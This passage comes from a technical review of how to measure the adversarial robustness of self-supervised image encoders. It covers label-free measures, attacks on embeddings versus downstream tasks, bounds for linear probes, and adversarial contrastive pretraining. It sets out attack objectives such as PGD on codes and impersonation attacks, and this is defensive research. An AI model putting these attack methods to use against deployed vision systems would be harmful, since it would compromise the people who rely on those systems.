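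The larger risk for a probe is that all of these minimum-norm attacks use gradients. Scionis and colleagues say that their method does not faithfully evaluate models that rely on gradient obfuscation. If an information-bottleneck encoder has flat regions in its loss, the whole curve could be too high. AutoAttack at one budget would at least include a random search, which doesn't need gradients.

Shared budgets also make results easier to compare. Because so many papers test CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a new result can be compared with old ones without rerunning the old models. A budget set by convention before the experiment also stops developers from choosing the one that favours their method. On colour-MNIST, that choice could decide whether AVAE appears better or worse than the Smooth Encoder trained at 0.1. The disadvantage is that developers know in advance which budget to train for.

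If the threat to a system is known, one budget may be all that matters. An engineer who can guarantee that no input changes by more than 0.05 has little reason to care about accuracy at 0.2. Most probes have no such guarantee, and Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the usual budgets.

How much information a single budget loses depends on the models. For the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested, ranking by L∞ accuracy at 8/255 gives almost the same order as ranking by area, and no model moves by more than two places. Under L2, a model trained against L1 attacks is 14th at the usual budget of 0.5 but third by area. The VAE encoders were also trained differently, some with a radius and some without, so comparing them at a single budget is risky.

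## The case for measuring the encoder without a probe

Even a full robustness curve describes only one encoder with one probe. A Smooth Encoder's score on CelebA depends heavily on the attribute, and testing all 17 attributes doesn't show how it would score on another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore propose measuring the encoder alone, without labels. They argue that labels always tie an evaluation to some task and can be incomplete, misleading or stereotyped.

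Measuring the encoder without a probe also matches what an attacker may know. Many developers build private classifiers on public encoders, so an attacker may know every weight of the encoder but nothing about the classifier. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker, who wants altered images that fool any classifier built on the encoder.

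### Attacks that aim at the code

These attacks still change the image, so they are input-space attacks, and they differ from ordinary PGD only in what they optimise. Let $d$ be a distance between codes, which in the main experiments is the L2 distance. The untargeted attack looks for the image in the ball around $x$ whose code is farthest from the original code:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(x)\big).$$

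The targeted attack picks another image $t$ and looks for the image near $x$ whose code is closest to that of $t$:

$$x_{\to t} = \arg\min_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(t)\big).$$

PGD approximates both. The untargeted version needs a random start, because at $x$ the distance is zero and its gradient gives no useful direction. Smooth Encoder training uses an untargeted attack of this kind, with a Wasserstein distance as $d$. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also use a third attack, which raises the encoder's own training loss over a batch of images.

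### The label-free measures

A raw distance between codes means little, because one encoder may spread its codes much more widely than another. The universal quantile compares the movement with the distances between ordinary images $x'$ and $x''$:

$$q = \Pr_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'),f(x'')) \le d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))\big].$$

If $q$ is 90%, the attack moved the code at least as far as the distance between 90% of random pairs of images. For targeted attacks, the relative quantile is the share of the original distance to the target that remains:

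$$\frac{d(f(x_{\to t}), f(t))}{d(f(x), f(t))}.$$

Some regions of the code space are more crowded than others, so the same movement can matter more in one place than in another. The breakaway risk takes this into account. It is the probability that the attacked code ends up closer to a random other image than to its own original:

$$\Pr_{x,x'}\big[d(f(\hat{x}),f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))\big].$$

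Nearest-neighbour accuracy is a stricter version, the share of images for which no other image in the dataset is closer:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(f(\hat{x}_i),f(x_i)) \le d(f(\hat{x}_i),f(x_j))\ \text{ for every } j\neq i\big].$$

In a collection of a million images, even a breakaway risk of 0.25% means that an average of 2,500 other images are closer to the attacked code than the original is.

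The overlap risk concerns two images that an attacker alters towards each other. It is the probability that the altered $x'$ comes closer to the code of $x$ than the altered $x$ does:

$$\Pr_{x,x'}\big[d(f(x), f(x'_{\to x})) < d(f(x), f(x_{\to x'}))\big].$$

The adversarial margin measures by how much:

$$\frac{d(f(x), f(x'_{\to x})) - d(f(x), f(x_{\to x'}))}{d(f(x), f(x'))}.$$

A negative margin means overlap. Finally, because gradient attacks can fail, Petrov and Kwiatkowska certify a radius $R$ in code space using a form of smoothing, such that $\Pr_\eta[\|f(x+\eta)-c\|_2 \le R] \ge 1/2$ for Gaussian noise $\eta$ and some centre $c$. They report $R$ as a universal quantile.

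### How the measures compare with probes

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six self-supervised encoders built on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, along with a ResNet-50 trained with labels. They ran the label-free attacks on 1,000 images from PASS, a dataset without people. They also ran their impersonation attack against linear probes on all seven encoders. This attack gives images of cats the codes of dogs, and vice versa, without using the probe. The figures below are percentages, and the last two columns are for 50 attack steps.

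| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Relative quantile, ε = 0.10 | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 0.120 | 92.5 | 27.9 | 89.9 |
| PixPro | 0.190 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 86.7 |
| AMDIM | 0.414 | 34.3 | 47.3 | 91.0 |
| SimCLRv2 | 0.039 | 45.6 | 38.6 | 88.6 |
| SimSiam | 0.146 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 80.6 |
| MOCO, non-semantic negatives | 0.211 | 93.5 | 22.3 | 85.6 |
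| MOCOv2 | 0.254 | 91.8 | 21.9 | 76.4 |

No encoder was best on every measure. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk and the highest breakaway risk, which is why Petrov and Kwiatkowska recommend reporting several measures.

The probe results weaken the case for measuring the encoder without a probe. AMDIM also resisted the targeted attack best, keeping 47.3% of the distance to the target, yet its probe was the easiest to fool. MOCOv2 kept the smallest share of the distance, and its probe was the hardest to fool. Across the seven encoders, the rank correlation between the relative quantile and impersonation success is about 0.7, whereas a useful robustness measure should correlate negatively with impersonation success. Seven encoders and one cat-and-dog task are thin evidence, but they don't support using the relative quantile to choose an encoder for a probe.

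The universal quantile also depends on the number of attack steps. After 5 untargeted steps at a budget of 0.10, it was 11% for PixPro and 92% for AMDIM, but after 50 steps it was 99.9% for every encoder in the table. Each step changed a pixel by only 0.001, so 5 steps could move it at most 0.005 from its random start. PixPro's advantage after 5 steps was therefore mostly against random noise with a small adversarial change added.

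Petrov and Kwiatkowska then fine-tuned MOCOv2 for 10 epochs on attacked images, once for each of their three attacks. They did the same with MOCOv3, a related encoder that uses a transformer. The ranges in this table cover the three fine-tuned versions.

| Measure, % | MOCOv2 | Fine-tuned | MOCOv3 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk | 0.254 | 0.000–0.049 | 0.230 | 0.285–0.406 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0 | 17.0–64.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
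| Overlap risk | 91.8 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 4.4–9.6 |
| Median adversarial margin | −16.5 | 61.5–76.0 | −3.4 | 18.0–26.6 |
| Impersonation success, 50 steps | 76.4 | 71.8–76.2 | 90.2 | 95.4–95.6 |

For MOCOv2, every label-free measure improved greatly, but impersonation at 50 steps hardly changed. The overlap risk of 0.0% comes from attacks of only 10 steps, so a longer attack might find some overlap. For MOCOv3, the overlap risk fell by more than 50 percentage points, but the probe became easier to fool, even with 3 attack steps. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that MOCOv3's fine-tuning may have been too gentle, and they list finding measures that better predict robustness on downstream tasks as future work.

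### A code with two coordinates

A label-free measure of how far the code moves can disagree with a probe, because a large movement is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error. Suppose an image has the code (1, 0), and a probe predicts its class from the sign of the first coordinate alone. A shift of (0, 5) takes the code to (1, 5) and leaves the prediction unchanged. A shift of (−1.1, 0) takes it to (−0.1, 0) and flips the prediction, although the code has moved less than a quarter as far.

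A defender of label-free measures can reply that another task may depend on the second coordinate. If a second probe predicts one class when that coordinate is below 2 and another when it is above 2, the shift of (0, 5) causes an error. Someone who publishes an encoder for unknown users therefore has good reason to care about movement in every direction, though some directions may encode nothing that anyone will ever want to classify.

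The reply doesn't help with the shorter shift. If the attacker can reach both codes, an untargeted attack selects (1, 5) because it is farther away. The first probe then passes the test, although a smaller change would have made it misclassify. We can conclude that this probe is safe only if no allowed image can move the code by 1, its distance from the probe's boundary.

### Attacking the embedding or the task

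In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) trained linear layers on frozen DINO and DINOv2 encoders, which are self-supervised vision transformers. The layers performed classification, segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) and depth estimation. For each task, they compared an untargeted attack on the embedding (the encoder's output) with an attack on the task's loss. Every attack used 20 steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

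They also tested a DINO encoder fine-tuned with DeACL, a method that needs no labels. DeACL keeps the codes of clean images close to those of the original encoder and moves the codes of attacked images towards the clean ones. The table gives their DINO results. Classification scores are accuracies and segmentation scores are the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, both in percent. Depth scores are errors, so lower is better.

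| Dataset | Standard: no attack | Embedding attack | Task attack | DeACL: no attack | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classes | 94 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 73 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100, classes | 76 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 55 | 3 |
| STL-10, classes | 98 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 83 | 23 |
| ADE20k, segmentation | 27 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 14 | 1 |
| CityScapes, segmentation | 45 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 31 | 3 |
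| PASCAL VOC, segmentation | 56 | 6 | 0 | 51 | 30 | 2 |
| NYU-Depth, depth error | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

On the standard encoder, attacking the embedding was almost as damaging as attacking the task, except for depth. On the DeACL encoder, the two attacks gave very different results. Attacking only the embedding gives an adversarial accuracy of 73% on CIFAR-10, but the true figure is at most 2%.

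Kowalczuk and colleagues think DeACL failed because they fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on other images. STL-10, the only dataset where it helped much against the task attack, comes from ImageNet. The budget may also have contributed, since the fine-tuning used 4/255 and the tests used 8/255. Neither explanation changes the comparison between the attacks, because both attacks used the same encoder and budget.

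Attacks on the embedding are better at damaging several tasks at once. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, held the distortion of the image fixed, at a root-mean-square change of about 1% of the pixel range. On a small DINOv2 encoder, these were the scores in percent after each attack:

| Attack | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
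| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| On the codes of image patches | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| On the code of the whole image | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| On the classifier | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch codes used neither task and came close to the best result on both. The segmentation attack was the strongest on its own task but left classification at 40.6%. These results support the argument that an encoder's weakness can spread to every task built on it, at least if the encoder is undefended. Retraining the encoder gives users some protection that a frozen encoder lacks. Pulfer and colleagues found that images crafted against the public encoders left fully fine-tuned versions with 84% to 92% accuracy.

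*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) also reports that a task-agnostic attack damages depth estimation less than an attack designed for that task. The paper attributes the difference to how finely depth depends on the relations between pixels.

### A bound that holds for every linear probe

Could a measurement of the encoder guarantee something about probes that nobody has trained yet? Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove that it can. They define an encoder's adversarial sensitivity as the average, over $n$ images, of the largest movement of the code:

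$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2 .$$

For a linear probe with the cross-entropy loss $L$, the average rise in loss under attack then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon} L(x_i+\delta,y_i) - L(x_i,y_i)\Big] \;\le\; 2\,\max_k\|w_k\|_2\; S .$$

If the code moves by $\Delta z$, the score for class $k$ changes by $w_k\cdot\Delta z$, which is at most $\|w_k\|_2\,\|\Delta z\|_2$. The cross-entropy can then change by at most twice the largest change in any score. Taking the largest $\|\Delta z\|_2$ for each image and averaging over images proves the bound. The labels appear only on the left side of the bound, so anyone can estimate $S$ before choosing a task.

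The theorem assumes a linear probe and a loss that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the scores. Softmax cross-entropy and several regression losses qualify. The perturbation budget may use any norm. To extend the result from these $n$ images to the whole population, Nern and colleagues also assume that the images are independent draws, that the model is fixed beforehand and that the loss never exceeds a constant $C$. The bound then gains a term $C\sqrt{\log(2/\rho)/(2n)}$ and holds with probability at least $1-\rho$.

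A companion theorem applies the condition behind Smooth Encoder training to one image at a time. The prediction for an image can't change if the furthest its code can move is less than the code's distance to the nearest decision boundary.

Nern and colleagues tested both results with probes on two adversarially trained encoders. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. In the table, the bound on the loss is the right-hand side of the inequality, calculated from their figures. The last column is the share of images that meet the companion theorem's condition.

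| Encoder and task | Sensitivity | Rise in loss | Bound on the rise | Adversarial accuracy | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, outdoor scenes | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 60 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.4 | 213 | 0% | 0% |
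| ImageNet, outdoor scenes | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The bound always held, but it was 12 to 55 times the measured rise in loss. Guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so a guarantee that the loss rises by no more than 8.6 has little practical use. The condition on predictions is more informative. Every image that met it withstood the attack, though many images that failed it did too.

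The bound is loose for two reasons. The proof assumes that the code moves straight along a weight vector, but much of the movement may run parallel to the boundary, like the shift of (0, 5). It also uses the same sensitivity value for all tasks. In a test on synthetic shapes, one ordinarily trained encoder had a sensitivity of 23.8 for every task, while the rescaled rise in error ranged from 1.20 for orientation to 3.32 for size. In practice, $S$ is estimated with PGD, and a failed search makes the estimate too low, so the calculated figure isn't a certificate.

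Sensitivity is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar images. The ImageNet encoder had a sensitivity of 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where the probe lost all its accuracy under attack. A developer could have anticipated this without any Fashion-MNIST labels. Sensitivity is a rough guide, though. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels a side instead of 256, sensitivity fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, but adversarial accuracy rose from 16% to 57%.

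Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, object to L2 distances between codes because an encoder can reduce them by shrinking its codes. They give each image a distribution of codes, as a VAE does, and measure movement with the KL divergence. If the loss on any example is at most $M$, then

$$\text{adversarial loss} \le \text{clean loss} + \frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x')\big)\Big]},$$

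where $x'$ ranges over the allowed changes to $x$. With $M = 3$ and an average worst-case divergence of 0.02, the loss can rise by at most 0.30. Capping the loss at 3 means giving every class a probability of at least 0.05, which uses up half the total with ten classes and nearly all of it with twenty. The bound also applies to a classifier that averages over random codes. A probe that reads only the mean gets no such guarantee, since two broad distributions can have a small divergence even if their means lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

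### Whether one labelled task can stand in for the rest

The need for label-free measures depends partly on how much an encoder's robustness varies between tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that encoders' vulnerability on ImageNet correlates strongly with the vulnerability of linear classifiers on other datasets. MoCoV3, for example, lost 54% of its accuracy under one attack on ImageNet and 56% on the other datasets. If this holds generally, a probe on one well-chosen dataset is enough to show which encoders will be more robust elsewhere. But even if encoders rank the same across datasets, a single encoder can be more robust on some tasks than on others, as the CelebA attributes show.

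*ProFeAT* (2024) also defends linear probing as an accurate way to compare pretrained representations. It argues mainly against fine-tuning the whole network, which changes the encoder being tested, and a label-free measure avoids that problem too.

A researcher with some labels can measure the encoder both with and without a probe. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, compares clean and altered images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and by how well a classifier separates patients with each disease from those without it. If the similarity falls sharply but the classifier does as well as before, the embedding has probably moved in directions that the classifier doesn't use, and a classifier for another disease might still lose accuracy.

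## How much of the score is due to the probe

Linear probes trained differently on the same frozen encoder can have different adversarial accuracies, even under the same attack on the same images. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, (1, 3) for every image of one class and (−1, −3) for every image of the other, and an attacker can move the first number by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 4 within the budget. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards the boundary with the widest margin, which has weights proportional to (1, 3). With those weights, the probe has perfect clean accuracy, but the attacker can lower the score of an image of the first class from 1 + 9 = 10 to 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so its adversarial accuracy is 0%. A probe that uses only the first number has the same clean accuracy, but its adversarial accuracy is 100%, because the attacker can lower the same image's score only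 from 1 to 0.5.

The score therefore depends on both the encoder and the probe. In experiments with self-supervised image encoders, the choice of linear probe usually matters much less than in this example, although few studies vary only the probe.

### Adversarial contrastive pretraining

Much of the evidence comes from encoders that researchers trained to resist attacks without using labels. They start from SimCLR. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the projection head's outputs for two altered versions of one image, the contrastive loss for $z_1$ is

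$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/t)}{\sum_{k\neq 1}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_k)/t)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $t$ is a constant, and the sum covers $z_2$ and the outputs for all the other images in the batch. Adversarial contrastive pretraining uses PGD to find a small change to the image that raises this loss, then updates the encoder to lower it.

Two early methods, RoCL and ACL, attack the cropped and recoloured versions of the image. Fan, Liu and colleagues point out in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) that a real attacker changes the whole image. Their method, AdvCL, attacks the original image and adds the result as a third version. With a standard probe, this gave 50.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with at most 43.5% when they attacked the altered versions. AdvCL also sorts the images into clusters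 and trains the encoder to predict the cluster, because a code learned without classes may lack the information that a robust classifier needs.

### Three ways to test the same encoder

Let $f$ be the pretrained encoder, $p$ the probe and $L$ the classification loss. Standard probe training, adversarial probe training and adversarial fine-tuning solve these three problems, in that order:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(p(f(x)),y)\big],$$

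$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(p(f(x+\delta)),y)\Big],$$

$$\min_{p,\,f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(p(f(x+\delta)),y)\Big].$$

Adversarial probe training attacks each training image through the encoder and the current probe but updates only the probe. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them.

Fan and colleagues compared AdvCL with RoCL, ACL, supervised adversarial training, and AP-DPE, which trains on puzzles such as putting the pieces of an image back in order. All the encoders are ResNet-18 networks, and the attacks have an L∞ budget of 8/255. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in percent. For adversarially trained probes, Fan and colleagues report accuracy only under 20-step PGD.

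| Pretraining | Standard probe: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adversarial probe: clean | PGD | Fine-tuned: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.8 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 79.1 | 46.8 | 79.9 | 46.2 |
| AP-DPE | 78.3 | 18.2 | 16.1 | – | – | 81.2 | 48.1 |
| RoCL | 79.9 | 39.5 | 28.4 | 77.3 | 43.1 | 81.0 | 47.9 |
| ACL | 77.9 | 42.9 | 39.1 | 77.7 | 45.4 | 82.2 | 49.3 |
| AdvCL | 80.9 | 50.5 | 42.6 | 79.4 | 52.0 | 83.6 | 49.8 |

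(*ProFeAT* lists 23.4% instead of 28.4% for RoCL under AutoAttack, with the other RoCL figures unchanged, so one of the two is probably a typing error. RoCL is fourth either way.)

Fine-tuning changes the ranking. Under AutoAttack with standard probes, the supervised encoder is second and AP-DPE is last. After fine-tuning, the supervised encoder is last and AP-DPE is third, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from 26.5 points to 3.6. The CIFAR-100 results have the same order in both tests. On STL-10, however, fine-tuning moved the supervised encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 from third of four to second, so fine-tuning doesn't always favour pretraining without labels.

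Adversarial probe training had a much smaller effect. It raised accuracy under PGD by 1.6 to 3.6 points, lowered clean accuracy by up to 2.6 points, and left the four encoders in the same order. But PGD is a weaker attack on some of these encoders than on others. With standard probes, AdvCL leads the supervised encoder by 6 points under PGD but by less than half a point under AutoAttack, so the encoders might also rank differently under AutoAttack when the probes are adversarially trained.

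AdvCL gained the least from adversarial probe training. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that its codes are already robust enough for a standard probe, but the codes could also contain little robust information for a better probe to use. AP-DPE's accuracy rose by 32 points with fine-tuning, either because the standard probe had missed robust information in the codes or because fine-tuning created it. Training a probe adversarially on the frozen encoder could help distinguish these explanations, which makes AP-DPE the most informative encoder to test this way.

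### When a different probe can't help

*ProFeAT* reports a case in which the encoder is almost certainly the cause of the low adversarial accuracy. A large network trained with labels on CIFAR-100, without any attacks, had 80.9% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy at 8/255. Training the probe adversarially gave 80.1% clean accuracy, and adversarial accuracy stayed at 0%. A slightly better linear probe exists, since one that always predicts the same class would score 1% on 100 equally common classes. But adversarial training favours any robust information in the code, and here it found none that was useful.

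The same paper shows that fine-tuning can make a robust encoder look non-robust. A network trained with TRADES, a form of supervised adversarial training, initially had 60.2% clean accuracy and 26.4% adversarial accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights on unaltered images raised clean accuracy to 76.1% and cut adversarial accuracy to 0.1%. Adversarial fine-tuning avoids this collapse, but according to the paper, its result depends on the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight given to robustness.

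A more flexible classifier isn't necessarily more robust. In the paper, replacing linear probes with two-layer networks on four frozen encoders raised clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points but lowered adversarial accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Nearest-neighbour classification in the code space seemed to add 3.5 to 6.6 points of adversarial accuracy, but those scores aren't comparable because the attack targeted the linear probe.

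### How the pretraining objective affects the probe

Adversarial contrastive pretraining often does well after fine-tuning but poorly with a frozen encoder. *ProFeAT* traces this to a mismatch between the pretraining task and the probe's task. It studies DeACL-style training, in which a new student encoder learns from the codes of an existing teacher encoder. A teacher trained by SimCLR learns to distinguish individual images rather than classes, so its final layer may encode classes only weakly, and a student that copies this layer may encode them even more weakly.

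The paper tested this on CIFAR-100, using the GAMA attack as a faster substitute for AutoAttack. The figures are percentages.

| Teacher | How the probe learns | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | From the labels | 50.7 | 24.6 |
| SimCLR | By matching the scores of a probe on the teacher | 54.5 | 23.2 |
| Supervised, trained by TRADES | From the labels | 54.9 | 27.2 |
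| SimCLR, student trained through a projection head | From the labels | 57.5 | 24.1 |

The first two rows seem to use the same student encoder, since the average similarity between the student's and teacher's codes is the same in both. If so, changing only the probe's loss raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points and lowered adversarial accuracy by 1.4 points. Matching the tasks improved adversarial accuracy only with the supervised teacher, although the paper describes both accuracies as improving. The projection head, which lets the student's codes differ from the teacher's, mainly raised clean accuracy.

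The complete method also uses a pretrained projection head, stronger image alterations and a different training attack. With standard probes on a large network, it slightly outperformed TRADES under AutoAttack, by 52.0% to 51.6% on CIFAR-10 and by 26.8% to 25.7% on CIFAR-100, and had higher clean accuracy on both datasets. On the smaller ResNet-18, TRADES had higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy. An encoder trained without labels can therefore support a standard probe about as well as an encoder from supervised adversarial training, at least on these datasets.

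The advantage can still depend on the test. When the paper moved large CIFAR-100 encoders to STL-10, standard probes had adversarial accuracies of 19.5% for ProFeAT, 13.5% for DeACL and 11.3% for the supervised encoder. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 31.2%, 30.0% and 31.0%. An 8-point lead over the supervised encoder had shrunk to 0.2 points. (The first set comes from AutoAttack and the second from GAMA, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.)

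### Eight encoders without adversarial training

Most encoders in ordinary use have had no adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compares seven such self-supervised encoders with a supervised one. All eight are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The study uses 18 attacks that alter each image separately and 16 that apply the same change to every image.

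The paper lists budgets of 0.25 and 1 for its L∞ PGD attacks without giving a pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace any image with any other, so the values are more likely 0.25/255 and 1/255. Both are far below the usual 8/255. Even so, PGD at the larger budget reduced every encoder's ImageNet accuracy to 1.5% or less.

The next table gives accuracies in percent. Its last three columns are averages over the 18 attacks on individual images, and the last two also average over nine smaller datasets. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training on unaltered images.

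| Encoder | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, PGD at 0.25 | ImageNet, 18 attacks | Nine datasets, linear probe | Nine datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 42.4 | 33.1 | 34.1 | 44.4 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 32.1 | 47.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 30.6 | 44.2 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 42.4 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 48.7 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 35.3 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 46.9 |
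| SwAV | 75.3 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 28.9 | 45.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 42.4 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 44.8 |

The paper says the self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust than the supervised one on ImageNet, but the supervised encoder beats three of the seven, both under PGD at 0.25 and on average over the 18 attacks. Weak attacks raise these averages, so they are not adversarial accuracies in the usual sense. One of the 18 attacks changes a single pixel and leaves every encoder with at least 66% accuracy. The Barlow Twins and VICReg scores agree to within 0.1 points on 16 of the 18 attacks, which is surprising for encoders with different training objectives and would be worth checking.

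On the nine smaller datasets, the supervised encoder has the lowest average with linear probes, 4.4 points below the average of the other seven encoders. After fine-tuning, it ranks third, 1.6 points above their average. On CIFAR-10, it instead drops to last after fine-tuning, while SwAV and DINO go from the lowest averages with linear probes (27.4% and 28.1%) to the highest (55.8% and 54.2%).

Clean accuracy is part of the explanation. With linear probes, the supervised encoder averages 74.6% on unaltered images from the nine datasets, compared with 78.9% for the others. After fine-tuning, all eight encoders are between 87% and 89%. Fine-tuning also changes some of the weaknesses that encoders acquired on ImageNet. For attacks on individual images, the rank correlation between encoders' losses on ImageNet and on the smaller datasets falls from 0.79 with linear probes to 0.12 after fine-tuning.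 For attacks that apply one change to every image, the correlation stays high after fine-tuning, at 0.88, so those weaknesses seem to largely persist.

The paper tries to separate the encoder's contribution to the accuracy loss from the probe's by comparing how far an attack rotates the vector of class scores with how far it rotates the code. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of the first rotation to the second is 3.1 for SwAV, whose probe loses 79% of its accuracy under a single-step attack, and 1.5 for SimCLR, whose probe loses 58%. A second ratio compares how far the two vectors move. Together, the ratios explain 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between probes, depending on the dataset.

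These fits are weak evidence about the probe's contribution. Each fit uses two ratios to explain eight encoders, and both ratios can change without any prediction changing. Adding the same constant to every class score changes the first ratio, and multiplying all codes by ten while dividing the probe's weights by ten changes the second.

### Fragile features and the training method

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* suggests another reason an advantage with linear probes might fade when the whole network learns from labels. The experiment starts with random noise and adjusts it until a trained classifier represents it almost exactly as it does a real photograph. With an ordinarily trained classifier, the result still looks like noise to a person but contains the fragile patterns that the classifier uses. With an adversarially trained classifier, the resulting images look more natural.

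The researchers then trained new encoders on these artificial images alone and fitted linear probes to them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, supervised training on the noise-like images gave 65% of the accuracy of training on real ones. For a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, the figure was only 14%. On CIFAR-10, a contrastive encoder reached 43% of its normal accuracy with the noise-like images and 79% with the natural-looking ones.

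Contrastive training may therefore leave out many of the fragile patterns that supervised training picks up, and a probe can't use patterns that are missing from the code. Fine-tuning with labels could put them back. This explanation would fit the results for the nine datasets but not those for CIFAR-10, and nobody has tested it on those eight encoders. The experiment took its fragile patterns only from supervised classifiers, so it shows that self-supervised encoders don't share these weaknesses, not that they have fewer weaknesses overall. Self-supervised encoders trained on the natural-looking images, which had the fragile patterns removed, were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack.

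### Reading a low score, a high score and the best of many

Write $A(f,p)$ for the true adversarial accuracy of probe $p$ on encoder $f$ at a given budget. The best that any linear probe could do is

$$A^*(f) = \max_{p} A(f,p).$$

This maximum over probes depends on the encoder, the task and the budget, but not on how a probe is trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* defines robustness with a similar maximum, but then describes it as the robustness of a probe with standard training. The two can be very different, as the encoder with two outputs shows.

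A low score with a standard probe shows that this probe is fragile. A better one may exist, so the score is not an upper bound on $A^*(f)$. Adversarial probe training is a sensible next step, but another low score would still leave some doubt, because the training may have missed a good probe.

Stronger evidence against an encoder comes from finding two images of different classes that an attacker can give the same code. Any classifier that reads this code, linear or not, must then fail on at least one of them. If 60% of the test images form separate pairs of this kind, no probe can have an adversarial accuracy above 70%.

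A high score is more informative about the encoder than a low one, provided the attack was strong. If an ordinary probe withstands every allowed change on 50% of the images, then $A^*(f)$ is at least 50%, and users can get this robustness without special training. But an attack gives only an upper bound on $A(f,p)$, which is itself a lower bound on $A^*(f)$, so the measured score can be above or below the best achievable one. A certified accuracy for the same probe would be a lower bound on both $A(f,p)$ and $A^*(f)$.

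The highest score over many probes is a better measure of the encoder, but it favors probes whose weaknesses the attack failed to find. Suppose 20 probes all have a true adversarial accuracy of 40%, and the attack overestimates each one by a random amount between 0 and 10 points. The highest measured score will probably be close to 50%. To reduce this error, a researcher can choose the probe on one set of images and then attack it again, with a stronger search, on another set. The result is still the accuracy a careful user could achieve, which may be much higher than what most users get from a standard probe.

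### Separating the two contributions

The direct way to measure the probe's contribution is to change how the probe learns while keeping the encoder, test images, budget and search effort fixed.

1. Vary the loss, for example by comparing cross-entropy with a loss that asks only for a minimum margin between classes.
2. Vary the regularisation from none to strong, since a penalty on large weights can change which parts of the code the probe relies on.
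3. Vary the training data, using all or some of the labels, and unaltered, noisy or attacked images.
4. Repeat each setting with several random seeds.
5. Run the attack afresh on every probe, because changes designed for one probe may not be the worst for another.

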